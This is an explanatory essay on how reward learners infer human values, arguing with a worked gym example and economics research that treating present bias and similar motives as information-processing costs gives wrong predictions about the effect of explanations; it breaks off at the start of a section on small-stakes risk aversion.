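# Wrong counterfactual predictions from modelling motivational biases as information-processing costs

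## Reward learners, information costs and three human biases

To serve a person well, an AI assistant needs some idea of what the person wants, but people seldom write that down in full. A *reward learner* is a system that infers what a person values from their behaviour, in the form of a reward function that gives each outcome a number. Since people make mistakes, a reward learner also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's values and beliefs lead to choices, including mistaken ones. One popular family of behavioural models attributes errors to the effort of finding out which option is better. If the errors have another source, such as impatience, a dislike of losses or a comfortable belief, the model may match a person's past choices quite well and still wrongly predict what the person would do with more or clearer information.

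Suppose a user pays for a gym membership, tells her assistant that she wants to exercise more, and stays at home four evenings out of five. The assistant has already explained the benefits once. It could explain them again, with better figures and a chart. It could also arrange for a friend to meet her at the door, move the session to lunchtime, or let her put down money that she forfeits if she stays at home. Or it could drop the subject, because perhaps she does not much want to go. Each response could be sensible, depending on why she skips. Another explanation would help if she has never understood what exercise would do for her, but not if she already understands and stays at home anyway.

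### From choices back to rewards

The usual method for learning rewards from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Economists have long done much the same as inverse reinforcement learning with data on consumers and firms. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and describe the largest published application they know of, a model with 360 million parameters that engineers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model estimated how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

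The step back from choice to reward is an application of Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a prior, a spread of probability over the reward functions the person might have. For each candidate it asks how likely the observed choice would be if the person had that reward function, and it shifts probability towards the candidates that make the choice likely:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

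The behavioural model is the middle term. Nothing in the data supplies it, and the designer has to put it in.

If the designer assumes that people never err, a single slip can rule out the person's true reward function altogether. So most systems assume noisy choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how far one such assumption stretches: it covers demonstrations, comparisons between two options, physical corrections of a robot's arm, even the act of switching the robot off. This is the *Boltzmann rule*. For an option c with reward r(c),

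P(c) = exp(α·r(c)) / Σ exp(α·r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she comes ever closer to choosing the best option every time. If one of two options is better by one unit, she picks it 73 per cent of the time when α is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when α is 3. Bad mistakes are rarer than small ones, which seems about right for many everyday choices.

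But under this rule, whatever the value of α, the option a person picks more often has the higher reward. A learner that observes the user staying at home instead of going to the gym four times in five must conclude that home is better for her, by about 1.4/α units, and more such evenings will only strengthen that conclusion. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could forecast that person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. False beliefs cause similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that the person likes walking.

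Fitting α to each person helps only to a limited extent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations in which a fitted value could not always capture systematic bias, and for one bias, optimism, it did little better than a default value. Getting the system to learn people's biases is also difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports an attempt in which the gain from learning the biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact but slightly wrong model of rationality with a neural network. In practice, someone therefore has to specify what kind of error people make.

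### Errors as the price of information

People may err because getting things right takes work. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024) defines information processing as attending to, remembering, aggregating and trading off the variables that bear on a decision. An *information-processing cost* is the effort or attention this takes. *Rational inattention* is the theory that people choose how much to attend by weighing the benefit of better choices against the information-processing cost.

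The economist Christopher Sims gave the theory its mathematical form in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). In his model, people's actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, measured as engineers measure the capacity of a communication line. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to choices from a list. Their decision maker does not know exactly what each option is worth. She decides what to find out and how thoroughly, incurs an information cost for it, and then takes the option that looks best given what she has learned.

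To put a price on learning, one needs a unit, and the theory borrows entropy from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. Two equally likely possibilities carry one bit of it, which a single yes-or-no question removes, and four equally likely possibilities carry two bits. The amount of information a person takes in is the amount by which she expects her uncertainty to fall, and the cost is that amount multiplied by λ, the price of one unit. Matějka and McKay proved that a person who makes the best of this trade-off chooses according to the rule

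P(a | state) = P(a)·exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P(b)·exp(v(b)/λ)

The state is how things really stand, whether or not the person knows it. P(a | state) is the probability that she picks option a in that state, and v(a) is option a's true value to her there. P(a) is how often she picks option a across all the states she might face, and it reflects what she believed before she looked into the matter. The denominator sums over every option b so that the probabilities add up to one.

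Suppose that the gym user goes on one evening in five overall, and that λ is 1. On an evening when going is actually worth 2 units more than staying at home, the rule gives a 65 per cent chance that she goes. On an evening when it is worth 2 units less, the chance is about 3 per cent. These chances match her overall rate if the good evenings make up a little over a quarter of the total. She usually chooses correctly, and when she doesn't, it is because finding out which option was better was not worth the effort.

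If λ falls to zero, she picks the best option every time. If λ is very high, she ignores the details of the evening and relies on her prior belief. Matějka and McKay also note that doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on her choices as halving the cost of information, because she looks harder when more is at stake. P(a) is also part of her strategy and shifts when λ changes, so we can't work out the effect of a lower information cost by changing only λ in the formula.

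When the options look alike to her in advance, P(a) is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the Boltzmann rule with α = 1/λ. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a related derivation, in which the Boltzmann rule is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent and investigates its options at a cost. A designer can use the Boltzmann rule simply to describe noise, but reading α as 1/λ adds the claims that the noise comes from missing information and that lowering the cost of information would reduce it.

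Entropy is one of several ways to measure the cost of attention, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to other choice rules. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost by counting the objects a driver keeps in mind. Its simulated drivers plan a route using only the objects they attend to, so a driver with a strong bias toward ignoring ice steers straight over two icy patches and may slide into a parked car. The method then infers the bias from the route. Using the behaviour of 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered some biases well and others, such as a tendency to overlook parked cars, less well. A driver who ignores ice in this way is not opposed to safety, and warning him about the ice would probably help.

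The Matějka–McKay model may also fit repeated choices poorly because, as Rawat and Rust note, it describes a single decision. Somebody who decides every evening whether to go to the gym learns as she goes, and a full model would have to track her changing beliefs.

### Present bias, loss aversion and motivated belief

A *motivational bias* is a systematic departure that comes from what a person wants or feels and can persist even when the person knows and understands the facts. The three usual candidates are present bias, loss aversion and motivated belief, but not everyone accepts the label for all three. Enke argues that much of the behaviour economists used to attribute to preferences reflects cognitive errors, though he has "little doubt" that many other regularities reflect genuine preferences that are richer than the standard model allows.

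*Present bias* is extra weight on immediate costs and rewards. Economists usually write it in the β–δ form, which David Laibson made standard in the 1990s. A person who looks ahead from today values a stream of payoffs u as

u(today) + β·[δ·u(tomorrow) + δ²·u(the day after) + …]

Here δ represents ordinary patience, a constant discount factor for each day of delay, and β is a further factor, below 1, applied to everything that is not happening now. Suppose a gym session takes 6 units of effort and later brings 10 units of health, and the user estimates both correctly throughout. Let β be 0.5 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1. On Sunday, both the effort and the health of Wednesday's session are in the future, so she halves both, gets 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and plans to go. On Wednesday evening the effort is immediate, so she halves only the health, gets 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, and stays at home.

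Her response depends on whether she foresees this. A *naive* person expects to want on Wednesday what she wanted on Sunday, so she makes the plan, breaks it, and makes it again the following week. A *sophisticated* person correctly predicts her lapse, so she may promise to meet a friend or decide that the membership is a waste of money. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two walkers who would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a donut shop. The naive one takes the shortest route, which passes the donut shop, and goes in. The sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid it.

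Evans and colleagues use a different curve, hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on an outcome falls with the delay d roughly as 1/(1 + d). It produces the same kind of reversal, where a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The choice of curve matters less than whether the learner allows for reversals. They tested their learner on someone who chose the donut shop on two occasions out of three. When its hypotheses included time inconsistency, the learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Without that hypothesis, it inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, observe that earlier theoretical work on what behaviour can reveal about rewards had considered only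 exponential discounters, who never reverse their plans in this way.

*Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. The idea comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a change from some reference point, often what they already have or what they paid. If losses count double, a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100 is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45, so a person declines it even though she can work out that it gains $5 on average. Similarly, a homeowner who paid $300,000 turns down an offer of $290,000, though he knows the market and would not buy the same house at that price today, because selling would mean taking a loss on what he paid.

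A *motivated belief* is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful to hold. For example, a man who gets out of breath on the stairs might tell himself that he is fit for his age and leave a letter from the clinic unopened. Reading the letter would take two minutes and almost no attention, but he could lose the comfort of the belief. A behavioural model can represent this by giving the belief its own reward, in addition to any reward from the actions it leads to. Motivated belief differs from the other two biases because the man may have the facts wrong, yet he has a reason to avoid being corrected.

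### Predicting choices and predicting the effect of an intervention

A reward learner may have to predict both what a person will do next under the conditions it has already observed and what the person would do under conditions that have not yet arisen, such as after a warning, a price change or a new default. The second is a *counterfactual prediction*.

Economists care about the difference because governments often ask them about policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so economists can learn very little directly from past sales about what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how those owners would buy, keep and trade cars at other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with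 a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions, but the reliability of that forecast depends on how accurately they modelled drivers' motives.

The first kind of forecast hardly needs an account of motives. Banerjee and colleagues note that directly imitating people's past behaviour works well when data are plentiful and conditions stay familiar. Rawat and Rust show that a model can succeed in this way without explaining the behaviour. Suppose we define a person's reward for each option as the logarithm of the proportion of times she picks it. For the gym user, this gives about −1.6 for going and −0.2 for staying at home, and the Boltzmann rule with α = 1 turns those rewards back into exactly one evening in five. But the rewards contain no information about effort, health, belief or delay, so we can't use them to predict how her behaviour would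 change if a friend were at the door.

Even if a learner models motives, training may give it little reward for getting them right. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that identifies the goal but makes a few small errors about how the work leads to it can score worse, in which case training on predictive accuracy alone would favour the first system. But only the second could predict that the person would stop if somebody cancelled the goal on day 50.

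An explanation is also an intervention. It changes what the user knows, or how much effort it takes her to know it, but not the length of her walk to the gym. The assistant has a long record of her evenings but has explained the benefits only once, so it has to rely almost entirely on the behavioural model to predict the effect of a second, clearer explanation.

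## Why the same choices can lead to opposite predictions about information

The assistant's forecast of what a second explanation would do can be badly wrong, and the argument for this has four premises.

1. A reward learner infers what a person values from choices that she made under one set of conditions, which include what she knew, what was at stake and when she had to decide.
2. Under a single set of conditions, a model that attributes her errors to the cost of information can fit her choices as well as a model that attributes them to a motive, such as impatience.
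3. The information-cost model implies that cheaper information will bring her choices closer to what is best for her, and that free information will remove her errors.
4. If her errors come from a motive and she already knows the facts, cheaper information will leave her choices as they were.

When a person's choices result from a motivational bias, a learner that attributes them to information-processing costs can fit her past choices perfectly and still wrongly predict that an explanation will change what she does.

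Premise 3 follows from Matějka and McKay's choice rule, and premise 4 is close to a definition of a motivational bias. People may well dispute whether present bias is a motive, but that dispute is about which people premise 4 describes.

Premise 2 is less obvious, but a theorem supports it. Fosgerau and colleagues consider models in which each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. They show that, for any such model and a given prior belief, a rationally inattentive person can have the same choice probabilities under a suitable measure of information cost. An impatient person whose choices are somewhat noisy fits such a model. The proof covers one prior at a time, so the match may not hold if the person's prior belief changes.

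### One user, two explanations

In a variation on the gym example, going takes the user 6 units of effort today and brings her 8 units of health later. She knows both figures. Her β is 0.6, and δ is still 1.

This is a realistic degree of present bias for a gym. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 in an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier also treat a visit as immediate effort with delayed health benefits.

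When the evening comes, going is worth 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2 to her, if we set staying at home to zero. Passing moods add noise with a scale of 1, which means α = 1 in the Boltzmann rule:

P(go) = 1/(1 + exp(1.2)) = 0.23

So she goes on 23 per cent of evenings. Without the extra weight on the present, each session is worth 8 − 6 = +2 to her.

Now suppose a reward learner has her attendance record and assumes rational inattention. It models her as perfectly patient but unsure whether a session is worth attending. Attending has a value of either +2 or −2 relative to staying at home, and her prior probability of +2 is q = 0.315. Each unit of information she acquires about the value reduces her utility by λ = 2.

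Every session is in fact worth +2, and the example gives the learner this value. The learner could not have inferred it from her attendance rate, but she may have told the assistant how much her health matters to her. To explain why she so often misses something worthwhile, the learner infers that she doubts the benefits and finds it tiresome to check.

### Solving the learner's model

To verify the fit, let P be her overall chance of going, before she has found out which case holds. Let a stand for the number exp(2/λ). With two options, Matějka and McKay's rule becomes

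P(go | +2) = P·a / (P·a + 1 − P)

P(go | −2) = P / (P + (1 − P)·a)

We still need to find P, and it is convenient to start from what she believes once she has finished investigating. Matějka and McKay prove that under her best strategy, she holds the same beliefs whenever she chooses a given option, because gathering information that doesn't affect her choice would be wasteful.

Let g be the probability she gives to the good case when she decides to go, and h the probability she gives to it when she decides to stay at home. Applying Bayes' rule to the two formulas gives

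g = a·h and 1 − h = a·(1 − g)

so that g = a/(a + 1) and h = 1/(a + 1). With λ = 2, a is exp(1) = 2.718. She therefore goes when she has become 73 per cent confident that it is worthwhile, and stays at home when her confidence has dropped to 27 per cent.

Investigating may raise or lower her confidence on a particular evening, but it can't be expected to push it in either direction. Her average belief afterwards must equal the belief she started with:

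P·g + (1 − P)·h = q

Substituting for g and h and solving for P gives

P = (q·a − (1 − q)) / (a − 1)

With q = 0.315, this is (0.856 − 0.685)/1.718, or about 0.10. Putting P back into the first formula gives P(go | +2) = 0.271/1.171 = 0.23, which matches the record.

Given her doubts, the user in the model would expect to go 10 per cent of the time, but she goes 23 per cent of the time when the session really is worthwhile, as it is every evening in this record. The formula for P holds as long as it gives a number between 0 and 1. If λ rose above about 2.57, the formula would give a negative number, and the user in the model would stop checking and never go.

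### Where the predictions part

The learner's predictions match the true user's behaviour on every evening so far. The table shows her chance of going under each of three changes, made one at a time.

| Change | Learner's prediction | True user |
|---|---|---|
| None (the evenings on record) | 23% | 23% |
| Cheaper information (λ falls from 2 to 0.5) | 96% | 23% |
| Doubled stakes (12 units of effort, 16 of health) | 72% | 8% |
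| Choosing a day ahead | 23% | 77% |

An assistant that explains the benefits more clearly is trying to make information easier to process. When λ falls to 0.5, a rises to exp(4) = 54.6, the formula gives P = 0.31, and the modelled user's chance of going to a worthwhile session becomes 96 per cent. The true user already knows the session's drawbacks and benefits, so her chance of going stays at 23 per cent.

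Doubling the stakes changes the learner's payoffs to +4 and −4, which makes a equal to exp(4/2) = 7.39 and P equal to 0.26. The user in the model now has more to gain or lose, so she investigates harder and goes 72 per cent of the time. For the true user, the health benefit and the effort have both doubled, but she discounts only the benefit. Going is now worth 0.6 × 16 − 12 = −2.4 to her in the evening, and her attendance drops to 8 per cent.

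In the last row, she has to decide the day before, perhaps by booking a session she can't cancel. The learner's model doesn't depend on timing, so its prediction stays at 23 per cent. For the true user, effort and health are now both in the future, so going is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2, and she chooses it 77 per cent of the time.

The learner correctly estimates the long-run value of a session but is wrong about what would get her to attend. An assistant relying on its predictions would keep explaining, which does nothing, and would expect no benefit from the early booking, which more than triples her attendance.

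A plain Boltzmann learner with α = 1 makes the reverse mistake. It wrongly infers that going is worth −1.2 to her, but it correctly predicts that an explanation will change nothing, because in its model she isn't missing any information.

Research on misspecification often concentrates on errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic behavioural model will be free of error, and examines whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. In the gym example, the learner has no error in the reward, but the assistant would still waste the user's time.

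In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true pattern of behaviour. The gym learner's model fits the recorded evenings, since q = 0.315 and λ = 2 reproduce the attendance rate. But it is misspecified once we include choices made a day ahead, because no values of q and λ give different predictions for tonight and tomorrow.

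More data of the same kind would not help, because a thousand more evenings would only make the 23 per cent figure more precise. Steinhardt compares the problem to fitting a straight line to part of a curve, where extra points from that part determine the line more precisely but don't make it fit the rest of the curve any better.

### How much depends on the numbers

The learner has two free parameters, q and λ, and only one frequency to fit, so a perfect match is easy to get. Many other pairs would fit equally well. With λ = 1, a prior of about 0.15 also gives 23 per cent, as does a prior of about 0.42 with λ = 4. If we cut λ to a quarter of its value, as in the table, the first pair predicts more than 99 per cent attendance and the second about 82 per cent. The size of the predicted improvement is therefore rather arbitrary, but all three versions of the learner predict a large one.

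The example also simplifies the noise in the true user's choices. If the noise grew in proportion to the stakes, doubling the stakes would leave her attendance at 23 per cent instead of 8, still far from 72. Some of the noise may also be confusion, which a clear explanation would reduce. If an explanation halved the noise scale, going would still be worth −1.2 to her in the evening, but she would act on that value more consistently, so her attendance would fall to 8 per cent. The learner would then be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

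The learner's model is also simplified, because the user in it never learns from the sessions she attends. But its form is standard, and econometricians still build on it. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), for example, develops a flexible class of models of inattentive people from Matějka and McKay's version.

### Data that would separate the models

Data with varied stakes or timing would distinguish the two explanations. If she goes less often when effort and benefit both double, or more often when she books ahead, that is evidence against the learner's model. An assistant might find some of this variation in its records, or an experimenter could create it.

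The learner's hypotheses also have to include the right explanation. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman called Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, this learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns almost to its initial estimate. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

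Changing the list of options can help too. Matějka and McKay show that adding an option can make an inattentive person more likely to choose an existing one. Suppose she has a safe option and a doubtful one, and she takes the safe one without checking. If we add a third option that could turn out very well or very badly, investigating may become worthwhile, and she may then discover that the doubtful option was the best of the three. An extra option can never have this effect in models with fixed values and random disturbances, including the one that describes the true gym user.

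People's forecasts of their own behaviour also help distinguish the two models. The user in the learner's model expects to go on only 10 per cent of evenings, because she thinks most sessions aren't worth it. A present-biased person who underestimates her bias makes the opposite error and overestimates how often she will go. Carrera and colleagues found that members behaved on average as if they believed their β to be 0.84. With that belief, the true user would forecast 0.84 × 8 − 6 = +0.72 for each evening and expect to go 67 per cent of the time, almost three times her actual rate.

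Real gym members also overestimate how often they will go. DellaVigna and Malmendier report a forecast of 9.5 visits a month against actual attendance of 4.17, although the forecast comes from a small survey in a shopping mall and the attendance from the records of three health clubs. The gap is hard to explain if members stay at home because they doubt that exercise is worthwhile. Present bias could explain it, but DellaVigna and Malmendier think members may instead overestimate how efficiently they will get things done.

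### When information can still help

By design, the user in the example already knows everything relevant, so more information would make no difference. Real users can be impatient and misinformed at the same time, and the learner that Evans and colleagues built allows for both.

Suppose the gym user thought a session brought only 5 units of health. Going would seem worth 0.6 × 5 − 6 = −3, and she would go about 5 per cent of the time. Telling her the true figure would raise the rate to 23 per cent, a more than fourfold increase, so the explanation could reasonably count as a success. But a second explanation would add nothing, and an assistant that had predicted 96 per cent could not account for the shortfall.

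If she doesn't realise how impatient she will be, learning this can change what she arranges beforehand, while the effort is still in the future. It won't make tonight's session more attractive, because going will still be worth −1.2 to her when the evening comes.

Carrera and colleagues tested this kind of information by showing some members their own past attendance and telling them, truthfully, that people at their gym tended to overestimate future visits. The average β that members perceived in themselves fell from 0.86 to 0.78, still well above the estimated 0.55. Showing members only their past visits had no meaningful effect on their beliefs. Members who received the fuller information became more aware of their bias, but they were less likely to sign up for a contract that penalised them for going too seldom.

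## The view that these biases are costs of processing information

The example in the last section assumed that the true gym user was impatient. Some economists doubt that people who behave like her are impatient in that sense. They think a person may care about next year's health exactly as much as tonight's comfort and still neglect her future health because she sees it less clearly. If that is true of the gym user, the learner that attributes her behaviour to the cost of information is correct, and the assistant should keep explaining.

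In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller than they are. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) turned this idea into a formal model. David Laibson also made the β–δ form standard. The paper begins with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance, takes it for a small one, and hits it. Her mistake about its size doesn't imply that she minded the bump less because it lay in the future.

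### How a patient person comes to look impatient

Suppose a person gives the future the same weight as the present. She doesn't know the true value u that a future event will have for her, so she has to imagine it. Imagining it gives her a signal s = u + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σε²·t. Here t is the delay before the event, so there is no noise for an event happening now.

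She also has a rough idea of what such events are usually worth, represented by a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σu². Gabaix and Laibson argue that zero is a natural mean because good and bad events are both common, and even a pleasant event has positive value only if it is better than whatever else she could have done with the time.

Bayes' rule tells her to weight each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The weight on the signal is therefore

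D(t) = (1/σε²t) / (1/σε²t + 1/σu²) = 1/(1 + αt), with α = σε²/σu²

The remaining weight goes to the prior mean, which is zero, so her best estimate is D(t)·s. The noise averages out over many forecasts, so on average she values the event at D(t)·u. A hyperbolic discounter would value it the same way. Gabaix and Laibson call this *as-if discounting*, since she doesn't discount anything.

If α is 0.1 per month, an event ten months away gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, so something worth 20 units seems to her, on average, to be worth 10. If she halved the variance of the noise, α would fall to 0.05 and the weight would rise to 0.67. With no noise, the weight would be 1 at every delay.

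The shape of the curve depends on how the noise grows with delay. If there is no noise about the present and equal noise about every later date, the weight is 1 for today and a constant below 1 for every later date, which is the β–δ form with δ = 1. The gym user's β of 0.6 results when the variance of the noise is two-thirds of σu². So she might be perfectly patient but see 8 units of health as 4.8. Going then seems worth −1.2, and with the same passing moods as before she goes on 23 per cent of evenings.

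An explanation would now help her a great deal. If it halved the noise variance, β would rise to 0.75, going would seem to be worth nothing either way, and she would go half the time. If it removed the noise she would go 88 per cent of the time. (These figures use her average forecast and leave out the extra scatter that noisy forecasts add to her choices.)

Like the impatient user, she would go 77 per cent of the time if she had to decide a day ahead, because the effort and the health benefit would shrink to the same degree. So the effect of early booking counts against the learner in the last section but not against this version of the view.

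Gabaix and Laibson also prove that a "confused social scientist" who assumes such a person truly discounts the future, and fits a discount function to that person's choices, will recover D(t), apart from a scaling factor. The scientist will then mistake it for a preference, which is the reverse of the gym learner's mistake.

### What the model predicts

One prediction is that people will change their minds. Take a reward of 10 units and another of 15 units that comes ten months later, with α still at 0.1. If the smaller reward is available today, the larger one seems to be worth 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, so she takes the smaller one. If both are 20 months further off, they seem to be worth 3.3 and 3.75, so she prefers to wait for the larger one.

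On this view, a person can reverse her plans as a present-biased person would without any failure of will, because she sees the smaller reward more clearly as it approaches. She does not want to bind herself in advance, because she would be choosing with less information. Gabaix and Laibson point out that few people buy products whose only purpose is to restrict them, although the demand for commitment is disputed.

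The model predicts that anything that improves foresight also makes people more patient. People should discount less if they are more intelligent, know the kind of choice well, or have time to think, and more if they are distracted or drunk. Gabaix and Laibson cite supporting evidence for each prediction. For instance, people with higher IQ scores have lower measured discount rates, and procrastination falls with experience of a task. Monkeys that choose between abstract rewards on a screen act as if they discount at 10 per cent per second, but they show very little discounting when the same choice takes the form of foraging.

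A motivational theory could explain some of this evidence just as well. Alcohol may weaken restraint as well as foresight, and intelligent people may simply be more patient. The monkey results are harder to explain by motivation, since the delays and rewards stayed comparable and mainly the familiarity of the task changed. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people who had to wait an hour before dividing some work between now and later chose more patiently than people who decided at once. But the wait may also have given their reluctance to work time to fade.

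Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight to coexist with true present bias, and they suggest distinguishing the two by observing what people learn. Experience should reduce discounting that comes from poor foresight, but it should leave present bias unchanged and teach the person that she needs a commitment.

### Shrinking dollars with no delay

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) reports the most direct experimental test. When people choose between money now and money later, they typically demand a much larger premium per year for a short wait than for a long one. Economists have usually attributed this hyperbolic pattern to people's attitude to time. Enke and colleagues tested whether it would persist if they removed the delay.

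They recruited 500 people online and gave each of them two sets of questions. In the ordinary set, a person says how much money today would be as good as a later payment, such as $50 in 12 months. In the other set, which they call atemporal mirrors, the payment comes immediately but is first "shrunk". The person might have to value $50 shrunk 12 times, by 4 per cent each time. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and anyone who gives any other answer stands to lose money. Oprea had earlier used the same idea to study lotteries.

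People made the same errors in the mirrors as they seemed to make about time. They undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. To compare the two sets of answers, Enke and colleagues converted each answer into an annual rate of impatience. A consistent discounter would have the same rate at every delay.

| Measure | Real delays | Mirrors | Correct answer in mirrors |
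|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual impatience for each extra year, or 12 extra steps | 5.6 points | 4.8 points | 0 |
| β fitted to the whole curve | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Change in annual impatience when both payments move 4 to 6 months (or steps) further off | −4.2 points | +3.8 points | 0 |

The first row suggests that difficulty with the calculation could produce 86 per cent of the pattern without impatience. The same people also tended to err in both sets. After Enke and colleagues controlled for the type of question, the correlation between a person's answers to matching problems was 0.34. Some of that correlation may come from the shared format, since someone who always picks an amount near the middle of the list will do so in both sets. Enke and colleagues would also count that habit as a response to difficulty.

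They also looked for signs of difficulty in ordinary choices about delay. After each choice, 645 further participants said how certain they were that their true valuation of the later payment lay within the range they had just given. Their *cognitive uncertainty* is how far they fell short of full certainty. Participants expressed some uncertainty in three-quarters of their decisions, and when they faced the same question twice, they answered it differently 60 per cent of the time. Impatience declined only a tenth as much in decisions with neither uncertainty nor inconsistency as in the rest.

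A confident answer may be wrong, and confident people may differ from others in ways unrelated to calculation. But the link also held within individuals, whose choices were more hyperbolic when they felt less sure of them.

In a third test, Enke and colleagues made the questions harder. For 302 people, they replaced either the amounts or the dates with arithmetic problems, so that $40 became (4×8/2) + (8×9/2) − 12, and allowed 25 seconds for each list of choices. Average cognitive uncertainty rose from 22 to 35 per cent, and impatience declined 28 per cent faster as the delay grew. Everyone who was given the arithmetic also faced the time limit, so time pressure may explain part of the effect.

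### What is left of present bias

The second row of the table shows that estimating β by fitting a curve to choices about money can find present bias where there is none. The usual method gave β = 0.85 for the mirrors, even though every payment in them arrives immediately. A reward learner that fitted a β–δ model to such choices would mistake arithmetic errors for weakness of will.

The bottom row uses a different method, the *front-end delay*, which compares two choices with the same wait, such as today versus six months from now and six months versus twelve months. If a person demands a larger premium when the earlier payment is today, the extra must come from something special about today. People did demand a larger premium in the real delays, but they demanded a smaller one in the mirrors. The effect in real delays didn't grow with cognitive uncertainty or with harder questions.

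Enke and colleagues conclude that the front-end delay gives a measure of present bias that isn't distorted by complexity. By that measure, the three groups they tested showed a small present bias, at 3 to 4 points of annual impatience. Their results are strong evidence that complexity bends the long-run discount curve, and some evidence that a preference for the present remains after accounting for complexity.

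These experiments all concern money, most of it hypothetical. One group of 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, with similar results. But a voucher is still an amount with a date attached, and a person who receives $50 today need not enjoy it today. Everyday decisions about effort, such as whether to get off the sofa, also don't require people to calculate compound interest. Enke and colleagues think that similar errors may affect choices about effort and consumption, but say that testing this will require new kinds of experiment.

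The mirrors are also a problem for Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which the noise comes from imagining the future, because valuing a mirror doesn't involve imagining the future. Enke and colleagues infer that the difficulty is more general and lies in combining several quantities into one value.

### Larger rewards and harder thinking

Gabaix and Laibson treat the amount of noise as given. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, let the person reduce it by thinking harder when enough is at stake, as in rational inattention. Under their assumptions the discount rate becomes

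α = 1/(b·r)

where r is the size of the reward and b measures how strongly she responds to larger ones.

This would explain the well-known magnitude effect. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task* gives the example of someone who would choose £15 now over £30 in three months, but £3,000 in three months over £1,500 now. With b = 0.05 and time in months, the £30 gets a weight of 0.33 and seems worth £10, so she takes the £15. The £3,000 gets a weight of 0.98, so she waits.

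If mental effort is responsible, prompting people to think should help most when the reward is small, because they already think hard about large rewards. Gershman and Bhui found this in data from 1,382 people, some of whom had to write two or three sentences justifying their answer. Those who wrote a justification were more patient, especially for small sums, and their answers were less scattered. Gershman and Bhui's model also fitted a second data set, from 1,284 Mexican students, clearly better than the standard alternatives they tested.

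The model did less well in their own experiment with 221 people, where a purely descriptive hyperbolic formula fitted best, although several of the predicted patterns appeared. The choices in all three data sets were hypothetical. The model also fails for losses, because it implies that a bill should hurt less the further off it is, whereas many people would rather pay at once to get it over with. The magnitude effect can also arise in other ways. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* shows that an agent that maximised its reward per unit of time would display it too.

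### Risk aversion from a blurred sense of size

The same reasoning can explain why most people turn down small bets on slightly favourable terms. A gradual decline in the value of extra money can't explain this, because a decline steep enough to matter over a few dollars would make people refuse extremely favourable bets over thousands. The usual explanation is loss aversion, but *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) offers one that doesn't need it.

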